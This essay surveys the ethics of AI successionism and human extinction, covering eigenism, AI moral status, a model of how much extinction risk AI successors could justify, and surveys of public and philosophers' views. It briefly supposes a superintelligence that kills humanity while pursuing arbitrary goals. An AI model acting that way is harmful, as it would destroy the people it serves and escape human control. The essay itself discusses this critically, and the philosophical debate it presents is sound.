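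Many people who don't want separate machines to replace us still want humans to become something else. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the term hides this group, who hope that future beings will be transformed versions of themselves. A biologist Samuel met in New York was excited about merging humans with AI but thought only a select group would make it through. If so, everyone else would be in much the same position as Panickssery's chimpanzees.

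Hendrycks thinks the main danger comes from utilitarians, because they refuse to give humans any special weight. The essay in AI Frontiers describes links between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. It claims that even people who would never choose extinction might accept a risk of it for vast numbers of happy AIs. For example, the public might vote to keep humans in control, but utilitarians inside a company might release an AI anyway because they thought it would govern better. Connor Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, also thinks the movement is too open to handing the future to AI.

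This could happen, but the evidence that anyone would do it is thin. The essay relies partly on who has married or lived with whom. Effective altruists have also put a lot of money and work into preventing human extinction. Utilitarians have reasons to keep humans in charge, since AIs might feel nothing, might suffer, or might not care about anyone's happiness. And a principle isn't wrong just because its conclusions are unwelcome, as the conclusions of impartiality would have been to slave owners.

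The essay recommends eigenism, a theory that each person should weight the wellbeing of others by how closely they are connected to that person. A mother can care most about her child, less about a stranger, and even less about an AI she has never met. This weighting alone doesn't rule out replacing humans with AIs, because small weights can add up. If each of 10²⁴ digital minds counted a billionth as much as a human, together they would count as much as 10¹⁵ humans.

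Eigenists can avoid this by limiting how much distant beings count for in total, but one critic points out that, on weights proposed for the theory, a family dog counts for about 75% as much as all strangers from other cultures put together.

Critics also worry that eigenism could excuse racism and sexism, because many people feel more connected to their own race or sex. Hendrycks denies that it does. Williams, who faced the same objection, thought racists usually defend their prejudice with false claims about other races, whereas people who save a human before an animal need no such claims. His reply doesn't address a racist who makes no false claims and simply prefers his own race.

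A better answer is that partiality can permit favouring someone without permitting harm to anyone else. A father may feed his own child first, but he may not steal another child's food. By the same principle, people may decline to create AIs that would take over the planet, because declining harms nobody who exists. Enslaving conscious AIs that already exist would be much harder to justify.

### What follows if AIs have moral status

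People in this dispute often merge three questions: whether AIs would have moral status, whether their existence would make up for the loss of ours, and whether that could justify risking or causing human deaths. Someone can answer yes to one and no to the next.

Most philosophers who discuss the moral status of AI think it depends largely on whether AIs are conscious. Peter Singer has said that a sentient AI would deserve at least the moral status of an animal, and perhaps nearly that of a human. Sauchelli doubts that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness, but agrees that an AI could deserve moral treatment without being one of us, as many animals do. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) would accept AIs as humanity's heirs if they were either sentient or rational. This is a lenient standard, since a machine that reasons but feels nothing may have no wellbeing.

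Having moral status doesn't make a being a replacement for anyone. If a man murders his neighbours and a happier family moves into their house, the new family matters just as much as the old one did, but their arrival makes up for at most the lost happiness, not the murder.

Successors are easier to accept if humanity is going to die out anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça think that humans have value that extinction would destroy, and that people facing a slow disaster, such as a worsening climate or a series of incurable viruses, should try to save some of it by building humanoid robots with the best human qualities. Finneron-Burns holds that a future in which intelligent life continues without humans is no better than extinction. That seems too strong. If an asteroid were certain to kill everyone next year, many people would want to leave behind conscious beings who would remember them and live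 well. They could still think it monstrous to build the same beings to replace people who could have lived.

Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that even a superintelligence that destroyed humanity would be a "super-successor", because humans would have created and educated it, and it would incorporate much of what they had been and done. But an AI could incorporate knowledge of everything people valued without sharing any of those values. If developers can't control an AI's goals, it may pursue an arbitrary goal that leads to a future without happy minds of any kind. Successionists who care about wellbeing therefore have nearly as much reason as anyone else to want AI safety research to succeed.

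### How much risk successors could justify

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, takes a more moderate position than the successionists. He thinks the death of every human would be a terrible tragedy, and he doesn't want AI to replace him or anyone else by force. But he denies that the loss would be astronomical, because AIs could build a valuable civilisation across the galaxy. He concludes that it can be right to speed up AI to save living people from disease, even if this slightly raises the risk of extinction.

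The extension of Bostrom's model in which humanity's survival is worth W years of life for each living person can include successors. Let s be the share of W that AIs would achieve, on average, if they killed everyone. If humanity is otherwise safe, launching a superintelligence now is better than never launching one if the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies

x < 1,360/(1,400 + (1 − s)W)

The table gives the highest acceptable risk for two values of W, the larger of which uses Sagan's 500 trillion future people:

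| Share of humanity's value that successors would achieve | W = 140,000 years | W = 6.25 million years |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1% | 0.02% |
| **50%** | 1.9% | 0.04% |
| **90%** | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| **99%** | 49% | 2.1% |
| **100%** | 97% | 97% |

AI successors would greatly raise the acceptable risk of human extinction only if they would achieve almost everything that humanity would have achieved. If there is a 10% chance that the AIs would feel nothing, the share they can be expected to achieve can't be above 90% unless conscious AIs would do better than humans. Barnett wants to accept only slightly more risk, and a lower share could justify some increase. But on Sagan's numbers, even a share of 90% leaves the highest acceptable risk at about 1 in 460.

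If successors would do better than humans, the share is above 100%. On Sagan's numbers, launching would then be right even if it was certain to kill everyone, as long as the AI civilisation was better than humanity's future by at least about one part in 156,000. That gain would make up for the 40 years that each living person would lose.

Someone who accepts the total view but rejects this conclusion can say that killing people is wrong even when it improves the total. A utilitarian who disagrees can still point out that nobody could estimate the value of an AI civilisation to anywhere near one part in 156,000. That is a good reason for caution, but it would no longer apply if the estimates became precise enough.

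### Which reasons for preserving humanity a successor could satisfy

Whether a successor would be good enough depends on what kind it is and on why someone wants humanity to continue. An upload is a copy of a person's mind that runs on a computer. If uploading works as its supporters hope, the copy keeps the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness.

| Reason to want humanity to continue | Uploads of living people | Conscious AIs that carry on human culture | Conscious AIs with other interests | AIs that feel nothing |
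|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Future wellbeing** | Yes, if their lives are good | Yes, if their lives are good | Yes, if their lives are good | No |
| **Humanity's own worth** | Largely | Partly | Very little | Very little |
| **Religious belief** | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Probably not |
| **Interests of the living** | Yes, if the upload is the same person | Only the wish for heirs | No | No |

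People who value the future for its total wellbeing should accept any conscious successor whose life goes well. On a person-affecting view, the happiness of future beings is no reason to create them, whether they are humans or their successors.

Parfit's other group, who care most about science, art and justice, should be more selective about AI successors. *Should The Future Be Human?* points out that almost any AI would study physics, since even one that only wanted to make paperclips could use physics to make them faster, but it might have no use for music. An AI society might also be more like a hive mind than a nation of individuals, and it is unclear what justice would mean with only one citizen.

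Frick values humanity partly for its language, reason, art, sensitivity to moral reasons and sense of history. An AI could have all of these and be valuable for its own sake. But it would be a new valuable thing, and Cohen's conservatism favours keeping the humanity that already exists unless the replacement would be far better.

Frick also describes a future in which each generation of humans starts from scratch and never learns that earlier generations existed. He says the species would survive, but much of what we mean by humanity would not. AIs that knew human history and saw themselves as part of it might therefore preserve more of what he cares about than those humans would.

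If Jonas was right that humans matter because they can take responsibility, an AI that understood moral reasons and acted on them might preserve that capacity, though Jonas wanted genuine human life to continue. Scheffler's reason applies to only some activities. A mathematician could be glad that AIs would build on her theorems, but because AIs don't get cancer, a cancer researcher couldn't take the same comfort.

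For believers, whether AI successors would preserve what is valuable about humanity depends largely on whether a machine could know God or have a soul. Even if it could, people who built machines instead of having children would disobey the command to be fruitful and multiply.

The interests of living people are the hardest for a successor to satisfy, because most people want themselves and their children to stay alive. An AI that killed them would frustrate that wish, however happy the AI was afterwards. Uploading might save them if each of us is a mind, but if each of us is a living organism, as animalists believe, it would kill the person and leave a copy who wrongly believed they had survived. A slow handover, in which people lived out their lives and freely chose to have machine heirs instead of children, could avoid harming anyone alive today. But few people want that now, and some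 who oppose succession fear that a society that came to prefer machine heirs wouldn't let the remaining humans have ordinary children.

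## What the public and philosophers judge about extinction

Philosophers on every side of this debate appeal to what most people think. Benatar bases his case on four judgements that he believes most people share, and Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about his three outcomes. Psychologists have begun to check such claims by asking people.

### Whether people think extinction would be bad

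In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78% of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked two groups of Americans and one group in China a similar question, with "neither good nor bad" as an option. In each group, 66% to 70% said extinction would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest chose neither. The groups were small, with 143 to 251 people each, but the answers were almost the same in both countries.

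Few people, then, agree with the pro-extinctionists. A larger minority, about a quarter, think extinction would be neither good nor bad. The survey doesn't show why. Some may think, like Epicurus, that nobody would be left to be harmed, and others may think the good and bad effects would cancel out.

Coleman and colleagues also asked people to rate a list of reasons why extinction would be bad. The strongest were that it would destroy all human progress, that it would break a duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would suffer. Most people apparently combine reasons that philosophers keep apart. But someone who agrees with a reason on a list may never have thought of it before.

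People in the 2019 study also rated whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not better") to 7 ("definitely better"). The average was 4.5. Anyone sure that adding happy people is neutral should have answered 1, so Broome's intuition of neutrality may be less common than philosophers suppose. Some people, though, may have been thinking of the pleasure a happy person gives to others.

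### Testing Parfit's prediction

Schubert and colleagues then tested whether people agree with Parfit that losing the last survivors is much worse than losing nearly everyone. They replaced his "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace sounds attractive in itself, and his "a nuclear war" with "a catastrophe". They also lowered the death toll in the smaller disaster from 99% to 80%, to make recovery more believable.

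Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

The 1,251 British and 855 American participants each saw one of five versions. One was about zebras instead of people. Another was about a catastrophe that made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded people of the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a wonderful future for humanity if it survived. The researchers showed only the plain version and the wonderful future to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. These are the shares who found extinction uniquely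 bad:

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| **Zebras** | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| **Sterility** | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| **Reminder** | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| **Wonderful future** | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

So Parfit was right about what other people think. Schubert and colleagues think most people focus on the victims, who are almost as numerous in the smaller disaster. People feel less for individual zebras, so the loss of the species stands out more. That fits Frick's comparison between valuing humanity and valuing a species. Decades of conservation campaigns may also have taught people to see the loss of an animal species, but not of their own, as a special kind of loss.

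Nobody dies early in the sterility version, so it comes close to the painless extinction that equivalence theorists and their opponents disagree about. Even so, more than half of the participants in both countries thought the greater difference was between no catastrophe and 80% of people becoming sterile. But being unable to have children is a serious harm to many people, so participants could still have been counting victims. Among Americans, the increase over the plain version was small enough to be due to chance.

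The test also misses people who hold a moderate version of Parfit's view. Out of eight billion people, the smaller disaster kills 6.4 billion, and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. Someone who thinks humanity's survival is worth four billion lives, in addition to the lives of its members, would judge going from 80% to 100% to be as bad as 5.6 billion deaths, which is still less than 6.4 billion. The test counts them among those who don't find extinction uniquely bad, even though they think it is an enormous further loss. Only someone who values humanity's survival at more than 4.8 billion lives would give Parfit's answer, so the low figures in the plain version don't show that most people hold an equivalence view.

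The researchers asked about the differences only if people had ranked the outcomes as expected, and 17% of the British participants who saw the plain version had not. Leaving them out doesn't explain the effect of the reminder, because the share who found extinction uniquely bad still rises from 19% to 39% if we include everyone who saw each version.

### A mistake corrected or an answer suggested

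The reminder was that humanity could still have a long future after a disaster that killed many people, because the survivors might recover, but would have no future if everyone died. The British Psychological Society, reporting on the study, took the results to mean that people share Parfit's view once they go beyond their gut feeling. Schubert and colleagues are more cautious, but they too suspect that more people would agree with Parfit if they thought about it carefully. In both countries, people who scored higher on a test of how reflectively they tend to answer questions were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

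The plain version's wording also supports this reading, because it never mentioned recovery. Anyone who assumed that civilisation would never recover from losing 80% of people had good reason to see less difference between that disaster and extinction. The reminder corrected that factual assumption, so it made sense for them to change their answer.

But the reminder may also have led people towards an answer. The researchers told them in bold type to consider the long-term consequences, and no version included a reminder favouring the other side. They could have reminded another group how many families would lose someone, or that people who are never born can't miss their lives. If these reminders had moved answers just as far the other way, the answers would probably reflect whatever people had just read. If they had made little difference, it would be more likely that people already take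 deaths into account and overlook the future. It would also help to ask the same people again a month later, without the reminder.

Even after reading a reminder about the future, half of the British participants and about three fifths of the Americans disagreed with Parfit, so forgetfulness doesn't explain their answer. They may care more about the people who would die.

The version with the wonderful future is different because it changes the facts, describing a world without war, crime or depression. A person can consistently think that extinction would be uniquely bad if it prevented that future, but not if it prevented the one they expect. The 183 Americans in the earlier survey expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected something better tended to think extinction worse. So most people seem to agree with Parfit that how bad extinction would be depends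 on how good the future would be, but don't seem to share his hopes for it. The rise may also have another cause, because only participants who read this version were told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture.

People focused on existential risk, who may have thought about the question for longest, agreed with Parfit without any prompting, but their agreement is weak evidence about what reflection leads to. The researchers found them through a newsletter and online groups for people who already cared about such causes. Many had probably read Parfit, and someone who disagreed with him would have been less likely to choose this cause. Only 28 of them answered the question about differences in the plain version.

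### Whether people would put extinction first

People's answers about priorities depend even more on the question. In one of the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In another, Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The first question listed no competing issues, which made it easier to agree that extinction should come first.

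The typical American in these surveys also wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk, more than the average of 8.1% of GDP in Jones's model. But they thought the world already spent 2%, which would be about $2 trillion a year. These figures show people want more spending, but they are a poor guide to how much.

Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing people's priorities. In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely a disaster that killed everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. They then answered the same question about human extinction, and their typical answer was 9.5%, compared with 20% among those who hadn't considered the city. Yet they were no more willing than the others to put preventing extinction ahead of healthcare or education. In another experiment, a 10-to-15-minute lesson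 on multiplying probabilities by stakes didn't change people's priorities either.

A small change in wording may have affected answers more than either experiment's treatment did. Both experiments used a scale from −3 (put other issues first) to +3 (put extinction first). People who received no treatment averaged +0.5 in the experiment whose question spelled out that extinction meant the entire human population being killed, and −0.7 in the other. The groups and the earlier questions also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

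These results are a reason not to read too much into polls about how likely extinction is. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September survey, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival from AI. Such concern depends on both how likely and how bad people think the outcome is. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of American voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% name AI as one of their two most important issues.

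These voters may still care about extinction. People in the other surveys said it would be bad and still ranked it below homelessness. A voter might expect AI to kill everyone, dread it, and still choose candidates for their healthcare policies because no party seems able to do anything about AI.

### Whether people would accept replacement by AI

Pollsters have often asked who should control AI, but much less often whether AI could take humanity's place. The closest evidence comes from surveys about building the kind of AI that might succeed us. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), 69% of Americans supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% a ban on AI smarter than humans. Most supporters of these bans would presumably not welcome smarter, sentient AIs as heirs. But some may want a ban because the AIs might suffer, which isn't a reason to think happy AIs would be poor successors.

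Support for human control is also widespread. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters of both parties want companies to build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down and keep them under control. The institute campaigns on the issue, but university researchers have found similar support. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final decision on matters such as loans or parole without human supervision.

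Other questions have produced very different answers. In a poll reported by Beliefnet, 41% of young American voters supported giving an advanced AI system control over most public policy, and 35% supported giving such a system authority over the world's largest armies. The question about armies gave reducing deaths in war as the purpose and mentioned no dangers. The two polls also asked different people about different decisions, so the wording can't explain the whole gap.

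Even answers to a direct question about replacement would be hard to interpret. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) cites a survey in which 24% of people thought AI could never be sentient and 38% weren't sure. Someone who believes machines can't feel may reject AI successors only because they expect a world without feeling, which a successionist like Shiller would reject too. A pollster could tell people to assume that the AIs are conscious and happy, but many might still not believe it. Respondents' views could also change quickly once they had dealt with AIs that seemed human.

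### The survey of philosophers

Professional philosophers should be better at keeping such questions apart. In July 2021, Torres and Bruce Tonn, a researcher at the University of Tennessee, invited philosophers, both professors and students, to take an anonymous survey of roughly 50 questions, announced in Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* (2021). The questions covered whether extinction would be good, bad or neutral, whether causing it would be wrong, and whether it would matter if everyone chose it or if a new species took our place.

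Most of the questions were about what Torres calls terminal extinction, in which the human population falls to zero, stays there forever and leaves no successors. Others were about humans evolving into a new, posthuman species. It wouldn't be terminal extinction if AIs carried on after us, so answers to the first group of questions wouldn't show what philosophers think of AI successors.

The survey has not yet shown what philosophers think about anything else either. Torres's list of publications, updated until late 2025, includes no paper on the results, and the announcement didn't give the number of respondents.

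The comments from philosophers who took the survey are still useful because they show how hard it is to ask these questions well. One question asked whether a world without humanity would be good. A commenter at Daily Nous pointed out that this could mean either good in itself or better than a world with humans. Someone could think that a planet full of happy animals would be good, but that adding people would make it better.

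Another philosopher chose "neither agree nor disagree" for many of the questions, perhaps most, because they required predictions that nobody could make. For instance, someone who judges outcomes by total wellbeing can't say whether the world would be better without humans until they know what would happen to animals. If many philosophers chose the neutral answer for this reason, a large neutral group in the results would reflect ignorance about the future rather than indifference to extinction.

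### How much these judgements count as evidence

Surveys show that most people already accept that extinction would be bad and that governments should try to prevent it, so campaigners can take this for granted in public. If their case also relies on the claim that extinction would be far worse than a disaster that killed 80% of people, they have to argue for it, because most people don't already accept it.

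Surveys don't settle whether the claim is true. If moral realists are right, a majority can be wrong about extinction just as it can be wrong about astronomy. Its judgement might still count as evidence if people reached it independently and for good reasons, but when a short reminder doubles the share of people who give an answer, their answers are weak evidence for either side. If value depends instead on what people care about, as Street thinks, surveys are more direct evidence. Even then, it probably depends on what people would care about after learning the facts and thinking them through, which a survey that takes a few minutes can't measure.

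Surveys also have a bias that better wording couldn't remove. Everyone who answers is alive, and so has a personal interest in the view that the deaths of living people matter most. The people whose lives extinction would prevent can't take part. Those who think merely possible people have claims can object that the majority is judging a question in which it has a stake, though those who reject such claims will see nothing unfair in this.
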